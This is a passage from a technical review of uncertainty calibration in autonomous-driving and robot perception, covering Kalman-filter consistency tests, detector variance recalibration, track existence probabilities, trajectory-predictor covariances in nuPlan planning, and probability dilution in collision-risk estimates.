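That average includes the measurements the gate rejects. Among the accepted ones it is only 1.9, because the gate has removed the large innovations that would have revealed the problem. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) studies this effect in filters that tune R from their own innovations. Even for a correct filter with a 99% gate in one dimension, the average over accepted innovations is about 0.92. A program that treats an average below 1 as a sign that R is too large will shrink R, which narrows the gate further.

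NIS also misses errors that repeat. Suppose a detector places a parked lorry a metre too close in every frame. The filter's prediction soon contains the same error as the next measurement, so the innovations are small and NIS looks normal. After ten frames with R = 1 m², no process noise and a vague starting estimate, the computed variance is 0.1 m² while the squared error is still 1 m². The same double counting affects semantic maps, and recalibrating R for single frames wouldn't help here either.

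Two recent evaluations found this combination. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) tracked drones by radio. Its NIS averaged 0.55 against an expected 3, and its NEES averaged 23 against an expected 4. Changing R moves both figures in the same direction, so no value of R could have fixed both. The paper attributes the remaining overconfidence to effects that its two-dimensional filter cannot represent. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026) tested a Kalman filter for nonlinear motion on View-of-Delft driving data. For position, 75% of the filter's NIS values but only 45% of its NEES values fell inside the range that should contain 90%.

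### Recalibrating a predicted variance

Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues measured the calibration of a lidar car detector's predicted variances in *Can We Trust You?* (2019). They extended PIXOR, an existing network, to predict variances for each box's position, length, width and orientation, and trained it on half of the labelled KITTI driving data. Calibration here means that, for example, 90% of the true values fall inside the predicted 90% intervals. The ECE averages the gap between the predicted and actual percentages over many such levels.

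The raw network's ECE averaged 0.159 over the class score and the six box quantities. Its position intervals were too narrow, and some cars lay partly outside their 95% intervals. During training, the position error on held-out data kept falling, but the calibration error began to rise about 20 passes after the variance training started. Guo and colleagues had seen the same kind of overfitting in classifiers.

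Feng and colleagues then fitted two corrections on a quarter of the labelled data and tested them on another quarter. Dividing each variance by a fitted temperature reduced the average ECE to 0.059, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.011. With only 0.4% of the fitting data, temperature scaling was still reliable but isotonic regression was not. Temperature scaling also suits tracking better because the corrected distribution is still Gaussian, as the Kalman filter requires. Isotonic regression produces a distribution of arbitrary shape, which an engineer must first reduce to a mean and a variance.

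The corrections fitted on KITTI were only partly effective on nuScenes, a driving dataset with different sensors, places and weather. Either one reduced the average ECE there from 0.218 to about 0.12. Refitting on 1% of the nuScenes data reduced it to 0.078 with temperature scaling and 0.030 with isotonic regression.

For a variance, the best single factor has a closed form, so no search is necessary. Küppers derives it from the Gaussian log-likelihood. If w multiplies every predicted standard deviation σ, the part of the loss that depends on w is

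N × log w + (1 / 2w²) × Σ (y − μ)² / σ²

where the sum runs over the N held-out detections. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = √[ (1/N) × Σ (y − μ)² / σ² ]

So w² is the average squared error in units of the predicted variance. For the example network, w² is 10, and multiplying R by 10 gives the correct 1 m².

A single correction factor cannot account for correlation between errors. For cars straight ahead, Feng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the error in the distance to the car's centre and the error in its length. The laser measures the near end of the car well and the far end poorly. Suppose the standard error is 0.3 m for the centre and 0.6 m for the length. Treating the two errors as independent gives a standard error of 0.42 m at both ends. Including the correlation gives 0.26 m at the near end and 0.54 m at the far end.

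### Box errors with heavy tails

The Kalman filter and the formula for w both rely on Gaussian errors. Küppers found that the box errors of a Faster R-CNN on COCO photographs look closer to a Cauchy distribution, which has a narrow peak and very heavy tails, than to a Gaussian one. The middle 99% of a Cauchy distribution's values span a range 64 times as wide as the middle half, compared with 3.8 times for a Gaussian. A Cauchy distribution has no variance, so strictly there is no correct R. Real box errors do have a variance, since boxes cannot leave the image, but a few very large errors can dominate it.

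With such errors, no Gaussian can match both the average squared error and the share of objects inside each interval. In Küppers's results for Faster R-CNN on street images, scaling the predicted variances by a single factor reduced their mismatch with the squared errors from 19.7 to 3.4, but raised the error in the intervals from 0.040 to 0.061. Isotonic regression reduced the error in the intervals to 0.017, but raised the variance mismatch to 39.2.

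Outliers also affect the fit. If 99 detections have squared errors equal to their predicted variance and one has a squared error 400 times its predicted variance, w² is about 5, so one bad box makes every detection's variance about five times larger. Leaving out the outliers can be worse. *CalibTrack* (Roberts, Iyer and Ayanian, 2026) left them out when fitting one factor to the hand-tuned covariances of a pedestrian tracker. On clear images, the covariances had been somewhat too large, with an average squared error 0.45 times the stated variance. The fitted factor shrank them to a ninth of their size, which raised that ratio to 4.0.

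Bhatt and colleagues try to prevent miscalibration during training. Their f-Cal loss divides each error in a batch by its predicted standard deviation and penalises the network if the results do not follow a standard Gaussian. On KITTI, the better calibrated of its two versions cut one measure of calibration error from 5.4% to 0.8%. The detector's mean average precision also fell, from 54.5% to 48.0%, although they write that the method does not sacrifice accuracy. On Cityscapes, another collection of street images, the drop was only about one point. They attribute the trade-off to real errors not being Gaussian as assumed, which agrees with Küppers's finding.

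### Starting, keeping and deleting tracks

A tracker also has to decide whether an object exists. *Optimizing Cooperative Multi-Object Tracking using Graph Signal Processing* (2025) does this without scores, confirming a track after a set number of consecutive matches and removing it after a set number of consecutive misses. Overconfident scores can't affect these counts, but a faint detection counts as much as a clear one.

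Other trackers apply thresholds to the scores. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) uses a rule from the tracker ByteTrack that lets high-scoring detections start new tracks but lets low-scoring ones only continue existing tracks, for example when a person is half hidden. The scores needn't be calibrated for this, but they must keep the scale they had when the engineer chose the thresholds. If a retrained network doubles its logits, a detection that used to score 0.60 scores 0.69 and may start a track it would not have started before.

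A third group uses the scores in Bayes' rule to compute an existence probability for each track. *Seg2Track++* (2026) updates this probability from the detection score, the overlap of the object's outlines and the degree of occlusion, and lets it decay while the track has no match. *Histogram-Probabilistic Multi-Hypothesis Tracking with Integrated Target Existence* (2025) confirms a track above 0.5 and deletes it below one in a million, but errors in probabilities that small barely change ECE.

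Küppers derives an update of this kind that treats the score correctly as a posterior. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = predicted odds × (odds of the score / odds of the detector's precision)

The precision is used as the prior. The predicted odds come from the previous frame and allow for the chance that a track has ended or become valid since then, which keeps the probability from approaching 1 as it does in a map. Suppose half of all boxes are correct and a track has a 5% chance of changing status in each frame. A long run of detections scored 0.8 then settles at an existence probability of 0.98. If the calibrated score for these detections is 0.6, the correct probability is 0.91, so the tracker's output implies that 2% of such tracks are false when the actual share is 9%.

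Calibrated detection scores do not guarantee calibrated confidence in a track. *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals* (2026) derives its detection confidence from measured detection rates, but deliberately gives no confidence for whole tracks. In its simulations, two drones shared one detection in about 74% of the intervals, so a confident detection could easily belong to the wrong drone.

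### Tracking before and after recalibration

Küppers tested both kinds of recalibration in one tracker. He used 200 video sequences from the Berkeley DeepDrive collection, at five frames per second, and fitted the recalibrations on half of them. A Faster R-CNN supplied the scores and a variance for each box coordinate. The Kalman filter used those variances as its measurement noise covariance R, and a 95% gate limited which detections could match a track. The tracker dropped tracks with an existence probability below 0.3, and the evaluation counted those above 0.5.

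The main measure is multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), which is 1 minus the ratio of total errors (false positives, missed objects and identity switches) to real objects. An identity switch occurs when an object's track changes its label.

| Recalibration | MOTA | False positives per frame | Missed objects per frame | Identity switches per object | Error of existence scores (ECE) | Error of position intervals |
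|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 3.06 | 3.16 | 2.23 | 0.174 | 0.107 |
| Scores, histogram binning | 44.2% | 1.52 | 4.12 | 1.68 | 0.075 | 0.117 |
| Scores, binning that also uses the box | 47.4% | 1.41 | 3.88 | 1.64 | 0.070 | 0.119 |
| Variances, one factor | 37.6% | 3.03 | 3.13 | 2.18 | 0.175 | 0.152 |
| Variances, factor varies with the prediction | 37.7% | 3.04 | 3.13 | 2.21 | 0.175 | 0.151 |
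| Variances, with correlations added | 34.9% | 3.18 | 3.19 | 2.38 | 0.176 | 0.073 |

Recalibrating the scores raised MOTA by up to 10.6 percentage points, mainly by removing more than half of the false positives. It also increased the number of missed objects by 23% or more. MOTA weights both errors equally, but for a car that has to brake for pedestrians, the extra misses could do more harm than the removed false positives would have done. Küppers points out this risk and suggests lowering the threshold to counter it.

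The fixed thresholds also make the gain hard to interpret. The raw scores were too high, so correcting them pushed many tracks below 0.5, much as a higher threshold would have done. An uncalibrated tracker with a better threshold might have achieved part of the same improvement, but the experiment did not include one. The existence scores clearly became more accurate, which benefits any component that uses them as probabilities, whatever the threshold.

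Two versions with recalibrated variances raised MOTA by less than one point, a small gain for a single split of the data. Both also made the intervals less accurate, as one would expect when a Gaussian is fitted to heavy-tailed errors. The version with the most accurate intervals had the worst tracking. Küppers suggests that its narrower intervals led the tracker to match fewer detections to existing tracks, and that the process noise should have been retuned for the new variances.

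### Good tracking with meaningless variances

Tuning for tracking accuracy can make the computed variances useless. Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram (2026), in *CANMOT*, tested Kalman trackers on nuScenes with nine measured quantities per object, so NEES should average 9. When they tuned Q and R for each class to maximise a version of MOTA, the tracker scored 73.8% and its NEES averaged 2,092. About 94% of the errors exceeded a limit that only 5% should exceed.

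This can happen because multiplying P, Q and R by the same number changes neither the filter's gain nor its estimates. The tracker of Osterburg and colleagues matches detections by box overlap and has no gate that depends on the covariances, so their overall size has almost no effect on its accuracy. Little in the search therefore favored realistic values.

Osterburg and colleagues got much better results by measuring R from the detector's actual errors in each class and tuning only Q. NEES fell to 20.4, and accuracy fell only 0.3 points, to 73.5%, but about a quarter of the errors still exceeded the 5% limit. When they measured both Q and R from data, NEES was between 42 and 52. Errors that persist from frame to frame and heavy-tailed errors are both plausible reasons, since measuring the average size of the errors corrects for neither.

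Roberts and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict a covariance for each detection in a system that tracks pedestrians using several cameras. Its ten inputs include the box size, the detection score and the disagreement between different estimates of depth. The training loss adds two terms to the Gaussian log-likelihood, one for the average NEES and one for the share of errors inside the predicted ellipses. The prediction takes 0.002 milliseconds per detection.

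Their system also separates two sources of error. A mistake in the assumed camera positions affects all detections, so it does not shrink when more cameras see the same person. Suppose seven cameras each have an independent variance of 0.07 m² and a shared variance of 0.03 m². Treating the total variance as independent gives a fused variance of 0.10/7 ≈ 0.014 m². Averaging only the independent part and then adding the shared part gives 0.07/7 + 0.03 = 0.04 m².

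The table compares four sources of R on clear images from WildTrack, a set of outdoor recordings with seven cameras. The detections and tracker were the same for all four. Roberts and colleagues apply NEES to single detections here and scale it so that the ideal is 1.

| Source of R | NEES (ideal 1) | Errors inside the 2σ ellipse (ideal 86.5%) | MOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned rule based on depth | 0.45 | 94.4% | 91.4% |
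| Rule scaled by detection score | 1.47 | 90.9% | 86.6% |
| Hand-tuned rule with one fitted factor | 4.00 | 80.3% | 89.3% |
| Covariance predicted for each detection | 1.13 | 90.0% | 88.5% |

The predicted covariances were the best calibrated, but the hand-tuned rule tracked best, with variances about twice as large as they should have been. A larger R widens the gate, so the tracker loses fewer genuine detections. However, the test covered only 40 frames. Over five test periods and three trackers, the predicted covariances averaged only 0.4 points below the hand-tuned rule in MOTA, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points between periods. With simulated bad weather and degraded images, the predicted covariances scored slightly higher than the rule with the tracker in the table, at 75.0% against 74.3%.

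An engineer who wants only good tracks can therefore tune R by hand and accept variances that are too large. Osterburg and colleagues warn that a planner that uses the covariances needs accurate ones, because overly large variances make it needlessly cautious and overly small ones can make it unsafe.

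## Simulated city driving: a planner that uses predicted covariances

A planner has to account for where other cars are now and where they will be in the next few seconds. A trajectory predictor is a neural network that takes a car's recent movements and outputs a distribution over its future positions, usually a mean and a covariance for each future moment. The planner keeps its own car out of the area where the covariance indicates the other car is likely to be.

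### From a covariance to a keep-out region

In symbols, a chance constraint with a limit of ε, say 5%, is

P(collision) ≤ ε

The planner then looks for the best path that satisfies the probability constraint. The predictor supplies the probability, so any guarantee applies to the estimated distribution and not the real one, as *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) points out.

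Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, turn the constraint into a shape on the road. Suppose the other car's centre o has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. With p = 1 − ε, the planner draws the ellipse of all positions that satisfy

(o − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (o − μ) ≤ β, where β = −2 ln(1 − p)

The left-hand side is the squared distance from the mean, measured in predicted standard deviations. If the prediction is right, the ellipse contains the other car's centre with probability p. For p = 95%, it reaches 2.45 standard deviations from the mean in every direction. Two parallel cars overlap if their centres are closer than one car length lengthwise and one car width sideways, so the planner extends the ellipse by those distances to get the region that the centre of its own car must stay out of.

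Suppose both cars are 1.9 m wide and the real standard deviation is 1 m in every direction. The table shows the region for three predictions.

| Predicted standard deviation | Margin added around the other car | Sideways distance required between centres | Real positions inside the "95%" ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m (overconfident) | 1.22 m | 3.12 m | 53% |
| 1 m (correct) | 2.45 m | 4.35 m | 95% |
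| 2 m (underconfident) | 4.90 m | 6.80 m | over 99.9% |

If the lanes are 3.5 m apart, only the overconfident prediction lets the car drive alongside the other one. The collision probability at that moment is 0.07% by the predicted covariance and 5.5% in reality.

This is the smallest region that avoids every position in the ellipse. Shah and colleagues also call it the smallest that guarantees the limit, but a smaller region would do so. At the edge of the region, a collision requires the other car to be 2.45 standard deviations from its predicted position in one particular direction, which has a probability of at most 0.7%. The planner is therefore about seven times more cautious than a 5% limit requires, which offsets some overconfidence but makes underconfidence more harmful. The region always grows with the covariance. By contrast, in planners that compute a collision probability directly,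 a very large covariance can make that probability smaller (probability dilution).

The planner extends the one in *Stochastic MPC with Multi-modal Predictions for Traffic Intersections* (Nair, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2021). Both planners apply the constraint separately to each possible future of another car, such as turning or going straight, and to each time step. The constraint therefore limits the risk from one car at one moment, and the risk over a whole plan can be higher. The planner carries out only the first action of each plan, then plans again with new predictions.

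### Two predictors

Shah and colleagues gave this planner predictions from two neural networks. *Trajectron++* (2020) introduced the older one, which predicts several possible futures for each road user and gives each future a probability. The network treats the class it receives from the perception system as certain. If that system misclassifies a car as a pedestrian, the predicted uncertainty can grow sharply and the planned path can change suddenly.

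*Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) introduced HAICU, built on the same framework, to address this. HAICU takes the full list of class probabilities as input, for example 60% car and 40% motorcycle. The only public driving data with such lists came from Lyft, and the probabilities were overconfident. Nearly every list gave one class a probability close to 1, even though 2.1% of road users had a most likely class that changed while the car was observing them. Ivanovic and colleagues therefore released PUP, a set of 1,637 scenes from Tokyo with less certain class probabilities.

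On PUP, the average error of the most likely predicted path over 3 seconds was 0.75 m for Trajectron++ and 0.65 m for HAICU. A version of HAICU that received only the top class had an error of 0.69 m, so more than half of the gain came from other changes, such as sharing network weights across classes and using one motion model for all road users. On the Lyft data, the full lists made almost no difference (0.43 m against 0.44 m), which is expected if they contain little information beyond the top class.

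### Closed-loop results on nuPlan

Shah and colleagues trained both networks on PUP and tested the planner on nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded city driving. The test was closed-loop, so each action moved the simulated car and the next plan started from its new position. They also tested a baseline that predicts every car will keep its current speed and heading, with a fixed variance of 0.02 m².

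According to the documentation of nuplan-devkit, the simulator's software, a scenario scores zero if the car causes a collision with a vehicle or person, leaves the road, drives far into oncoming traffic or covers less than about a fifth of the human driver's distance. Otherwise the score is a weighted average of progress (the distance covered relative to the human driver), comfort, speed-limit compliance and time to collision, with a maximum of 1. The table shows average scores with standard errors.

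| Predictor | Score, 3-second horizon | Score, 8-second horizon | Progress, 8-second horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.68 ± 0.08 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.11 |
| Constant velocity | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.77 ± 0.07 |

At 8 seconds, HAICU leads Trajectron++ by 0.24, more than three times the standard error of the difference (about 0.07). It leads constant velocity by 0.07, with a standard error of 0.06, and all the differences at 3 seconds are similarly uncertain. Shah and colleagues do not give the number of scenarios. If the standard errors describe variation between scenarios, a standard error of 0.06 for scores between 0 and 1 implies at most about 80 scenarios. A scenario-by-scenario comparison might settle some of the smaller differences, but the paper does not include one.

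The score is zero if the car crashes or hardly moves, and Shah and colleagues do not report collisions separately. The car's low progress with Trajectron++ suggests that excessive caution caused at least part of the low score.

For comparison, the winner of nuPlan's planning challenge averaged 0.895 over three kinds of test, including this one, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024). The highest-scoring closed-loop planner there was mostly rule-based. Simulated traffic may have helped such planners, because the other cars follow a simple rule that sets their speed by the distance to whatever is ahead. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with cars driven by a learned model, the rule-based planners lost their advantage. This simple traffic may also favour the constant-velocity baseline.

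### What the class probabilities contributed

HAICU had no class probabilities to use in the closed-loop runs, because nuPlan doesn't supply them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that nuPlan lacks them, but attribute HAICU's better results to its use of class uncertainty. They also describe the class probability input as the only difference between the two networks, whereas Ivanovic and colleagues list several others. Those other differences, or chance differences in training, must account for the gap at 8 seconds.

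An earlier experiment by much of the same group did supply class probabilities. In *On the Importance of Uncertainty Calibration in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Ivanovic, Itkina and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier version of the planner on PUP. HAICU predicted better than Trajectron++, but the resulting plans were nearly identical. They differed from the human driver's path by an average of 0.449 m with HAICU and 0.454 m with Trajectron++. The test was open-loop, meaning the car returned to its recorded position at every step, so small differences between plans could not build up. The value of class probabilities in closed-loop planning is therefore still untested.

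### Sharpness and calibration

Shah and colleagues' second explanation is that HAICU's distributions are better calibrated, which would mean that 90% regions contain 90% of the real positions. *ELLIPSE* (2026), which predicts waypoints for a robot, shows why calibration needs to be measured separately from sharpness, which is how small the regions are. In a deliberately difficult test, its sharpest 90% regions had average areas of 0.06 to 0.72 m², depending on the waypoint, but contained only 61% to 73% of the real positions. Recalibration on more varied data raised the share to between 87% and 90%, but increased the average areas to between 0.22 and 1.57 m².

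The table gives the prediction measures on nuPlan for the 8-second horizon. The position error is that of the best of five sampled paths.

| Measure | HAICU | Trajectron++ | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position error | 5.70 m | 4.71 m | 3.87 m |
| ECE | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 1.95 | 3.29 | 1,720 |
| Entropy | 2.74 | 4.61 | −1.07 |
| Standard deviation that gives this entropy | 0.95 m | 2.4 m | 0.14 m |

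The two networks have the same ECE except at 3 seconds, where HAICU's is slightly worse (0.19 against 0.17). On PUP, HAICU's ECE is worse at 3 seconds (0.20 against 0.16) and better at 8 seconds (0.14 against 0.16). The claim that HAICU is better calibrated is based on log-likelihood and entropy instead.

Entropy measures only sharpness, because its formula does not include the cars' real positions. The entropy of a Gaussian with the same variance σ² in both directions is ln(2πe·σ²), and solving for σ gives the standard deviations in the last row. At a 95% level, a standard deviation of 2.4 m adds a margin of nearly 6 m around each car, and 0.95 m adds 2.3 m. The planner therefore had much more free road with HAICU, whether or not the smaller margins were accurate.

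Log-likelihood uses the real positions, but it also depends on sharpness. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (2021) notes that an infinitely narrow spike on the real position gets the best possible value. HAICU's lower figure means its distributions are better overall by this measure, but the figure does not separate calibration from sharpness.

Shah and colleagues also conclude that log-likelihood and entropy predict planning performance better than position error does. Position error ranks the predictors badly, since HAICU has the largest error and the best score. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) had already found that accuracy on fixed data is a poor guide to driving performance. But log-likelihood also ranks the predictors badly. The constant-velocity baseline has by far the worst log-likelihood, yet the planner drove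 better with it than with Trajectron++.

That baseline is extremely overconfident about moving cars, because it assigns a standard deviation of 14 cm to a position 8 seconds ahead. This overconfidence is hard to see in the ECE. Suppose half the cars are parked exactly where the baseline predicts and the other half are far outside their regions. The regions then contain half of the real positions at every stated percentage, and the average gap between the stated and actual percentages, expressed as fractions, is only 0.25. Shah and colleagues measure the gap at right angles to the diagonal, which reduces it to 0.18.

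The baseline's good score shows that overconfidence doesn't necessarily cause bad driving in this simulator. Frequent replanning corrects distant errors before they matter, and the cars behind the simulated car brake for it. Neither helps if another road user does something unexpected at close range.

### Multiplying the covariances

Shah and colleagues then multiplied every predicted covariance by a fixed factor before passing it to the planner. This changes the size of the ellipses but not their centres or shapes.

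| Factor | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The standard errors are between 0.03 and 0.06. HAICU's drop from 0.77 at a factor of 1/3 to 0.64 at 5 is more than twice the standard error of the difference. Its gain from 0.73 to 0.77 is small enough to be due to chance. Unscaled HAICU also scored 0.79 in the main 8-second test, above every value in this row.

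Shah and colleagues conclude from these results and the ECE that both networks were underconfident on nuPlan. Neither is strong evidence by itself. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and smaller regions could raise the score even if the covariances were right, because the score rewards progress and the keep-out region is larger than the limit requires. However, comparing log-likelihood with entropy supports their conclusion. A calibrated Gaussian's average negative log-likelihood equals its entropy, but both networks' average is well below the entropy, as it would be if the real errors were smaller than predicted. This is only a rough check for predictions that combine several Gaussians.

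They also say that HAICU responds predictably to scaling and Trajectron++ erratically, and attribute the difference to calibration. The scores do not support this, since Trajectron++'s scores fall at least as steadily as HAICU's. Trajectron++'s progress and time to collision do vary without a pattern, but mostly within their standard errors.

The size of the ellipses may explain part of the gap between the two networks, and their positions or shapes probably explain the rest. Multiplying HAICU's covariances by 5 raises their entropy to about 4.35, close to the 4.61 of unscaled Trajectron++, and shrinks HAICU's lead from 0.17 to 0.08, about one standard error. But dividing the covariances of Trajectron++ by 4 hardly improves its score, even though its ellipses are then about as large as HAICU's are when its covariances are multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2.

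Two results hold despite these objections. With the same planner, HAICU's predictions led to clearly better driving than those of Trajectron++ at the 8-second horizon, though the experiment does not isolate the cause. Making HAICU's covariances several times larger also made the driving worse.

### Other tests of calibrated predictions

The direction of the error depends on the data. *Expanding the Deployment Envelope of Behavior Prediction via Adaptive Meta-Learning* (2022) found that Trajectron++ tends to be overconfident about pedestrians. *CCTR* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports overconfidence in four car predictors on the Argoverse driving data, with an ECE near 0.15. But its formula counts a position as inside the predicted region only if both coordinates are below their predicted p-quantiles. If the two errors are independent, this happens with probability p² even for a perfectly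 calibrated predictor, so that predictor would also look overconfident, with an ECE of about 0.17.

Their planning results do not depend on that formula. For one predictor, scaling all variances by a single fitted factor reduced the distance between the planned path and the human driver's from 8.6 to 6.7 m. Using a separate factor for each prediction reduced it to 4.6 m. The predicted positions were practically unchanged, so the improvement came from the variances. However, similarity to human driving does not directly measure safety.

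*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) kept each network's architecture and changed only its training. It replaced the log-likelihood loss with one that penalises predicted regions containing the wrong share of real positions, and added a term for position error. With log-likelihood, a pedestrian predictor called Social-LSTM was underconfident near the mean and overconfident further out. Its one-standard-deviation ellipses contained about 54% of the real positions instead of the expected 39%, and its three-standard-deviation ellipses 89% instead of 99%. The new loss brought these shares to 48% and 94%. For a planner that uses the three-standard-deviation ellipses, real positions would have fallen outside them eleven times as often as expected with the old loss, and six times as often with the new one.

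A simulated robot then moved through recorded crowds, using each of four predictors in each of four places. The new loss raised the share of successful runs in ten of the sixteen comparisons and lowered it in five, a split that chance could easily produce. The average success rate rose from 83% to 86%. In several of the improved cases the position error was slightly larger than before, so the improvement there more likely came from better regions. The robot often took longer routes because it kept out of larger regions or waited for people to pass.

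## A robot among pedestrians: collision limits computed from wrong uncertainties

A robot that plans a path through a crowd must estimate its own position and where people will walk, and both estimates come with a covariance. In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) deliberately made these covariances too large or too small in simulation. They then compared the planner's computed collision risk with the collisions that occurred, a check that researchers seldom apply to planners.

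The simulated robot is a small wheeled TurtleBot3 with a top speed of 1 m/s. It drives 36 m along a corridor 6 m wide and 40 m long while pedestrians walk past it and across its path. The corridor has no landmarks, so the robot estimates its position mostly by counting wheel turns, and the error grows as it drives.

### A planner that samples its paths

The planner uses a method called model predictive path integral control (MPPI). It repeats these steps 20 times a second:

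1. Take the commands of the previous plan and add random noise to make 400 variants.
2. Simulate each variant for 2 seconds, in 40 steps of 0.05 seconds.
3. Compute the probability of a collision at each step and add a penalty proportional to it to the path's cost.
4. Reject paths on which this probability exceeds a fixed limit.
5. Average the commands of the remaining paths, giving the cheapest ones the most weight, and carry out only the first command.

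Step 3 builds on the planner in *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (Trevisan, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025). That planner draws 20,000 random points around the sampled paths and adds up the predicted probability of a pedestrian at each point inside the robot's collision zone. It treats the robot's own position as exact. Serfling and colleagues instead weight each point by the probability that the robot's footprint covers it, given the uncertainty in the robot's position.

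### Predicted risk and recorded collisions

Serfling and colleagues tested all four combinations of overconfident and underconfident inputs, with at least 100 runs each. They used a tracking-filter consistency test to check that the covariances were wrong in the intended direction.

They recorded a collision for every time step in which the centres of the robot and a pedestrian were less than 0.8 m apart, the sum of the assumed radii of the robot (0.3 m) and a person (0.5 m). They used the Brier score and log loss to compare the planner's computed risk for each step with this outcome, 1 or 0. The table gives the results for the densest of three scenes. Its last column, calculated from the collision rate, shows the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to that rate.

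| Pedestrian prediction | Localisation | Success | Travel time | Mean predicted risk | Time steps in collision | Brier score | Brier score, constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 88% | 47.3 s | 0.09% | 4.8% | 0.047 | 0.046 |
| Overconfident | Underconfident | 47% | 46.7 s | 0.04% | 5.3% | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| Underconfident | Overconfident | 95% | 56.9 s | 1.59% | 4.1% | 0.035 | 0.039 |
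| Underconfident | Underconfident | 67% | 47.1 s | 0.76% | 4.8% | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| Default | Default | 78% | 48.2 s | – | 4.2% | – | – |

The predicted risk was too low in all four combinations, by a factor of more than 50 when both inputs were overconfident and by a factor of 2.6 in the best case. When prediction was overconfident, the planner's risk estimates were less accurate than a single number used for every scene.

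The problem is clearer in the log loss, which was 1.04 with both inputs overconfident, compared with 0.19 for the constant forecast. At a collision rate of 4.8%, a log loss of 1.04 means the typical risk computed for a time step in collision was about 4 in 10 billion, which is too low for any collision limit to work.

"Success" here means coming within 2 m of the goal, even if the robot hit people on the way. The other columns cover only successful runs, so in the second row they leave out more than half of the runs. The collision rates are therefore a poor basis for comparing how safe the conditions are.

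### Overcaution and the freezing robot

When only the pedestrian prediction was underconfident, the robot reached its goal most often, in 95% of runs, but took about 10 seconds longer than when both inputs were overconfident. Its average speed fell from 0.80 to 0.72 m/s. Serfling and colleagues call this the freezing robot problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) uses that term for cases where the planner finds every way forward unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres even though a path usually exists. By that definition, the robot here was overcautious but not frozen.

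Large covariances are one possible cause of freezing. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes an "uncertainty explosion", in which the predicted regions around the pedestrians grow until together they block every path.

Trautman argues that uncertainty has little to do with why robots get stuck in dense crowds. People in a crowd make room for each other, and a planner that does not model this will find no way through a dense crowd even if it has everyone's exact path. In a study of 488 runs, he tested several planners in a university dining hall at its busiest times. The planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that did. Correct covariances would therefore make a robot less cautious where overly large ones had slowed it down, but they would not keep it from getting stuck in dense crowds.

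### Probability dilution

The robot became less cautious when both inputs were made underconfident. Its speed rose back to 0.80 m/s, its success rate fell from 95% to 67%, and the mean predicted risk halved. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution, in which a very large covariance lowers the computed probability of a collision.

Suppose a planner expects an obstacle 1.5 m away along one axis, and a collision occurs if the real distance is below 0.8 m. If the error is Gaussian with standard deviation s, the computed risk is

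P(collision) = Φ(−0.7/s) − Φ(−2.3/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 0.7 m and 2.3 m are the distances from the expected position to the near and far edges of the collision zone.

| Standard deviation | 0.2 m | 0.5 m | 1 m | 1.4 m | 5 m | 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed risk | 0.02% | 8% | 23% | 26% | 12% | 6% |

At first, a larger standard deviation moves more of the distribution into the collision zone. Once the standard deviation exceeds 1.4 m, increasing it further spreads the distribution so widely that less of it remains in the zone. The risk falls faster in two dimensions, because the probability spreads over an area. With a circular zone of radius 0.8 m and a standard deviation of 10 m in both directions, the risk is only 0.3%. A planner with a 5% limit would accept this path, even though the obstacle could be almost anywhere.

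Satellite operators have known of this effect for longer. They use the uncertainty in two objects' orbits to compute the probability that they will collide, and typically manoeuvre if it reaches 1 in 10,000. Hejduk, Snow and Newman explain the problem in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* using the example of two cars in a large car park. If we know only that both cars are somewhere in it, the probability that they are side by side is low. But it is low because we lack information, and better information might show that the cars are adjacent.

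In 2019 Balch, Martin and Ferson presented dilution as a case of a more general problem they called false confidence. They showed that noisier data tend to raise the computed confidence that two satellites will miss each other, even when they are on a collision course. *Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) gives a simple example. Two satellites collide if they pass less than 2.00 units apart, and their true distance is 1.99. Suppose the measured distance is 5.00, with a measurement error of 2.5 units along each axis. The usual Bayesian calculation then gives a collision probability of just under 5%.

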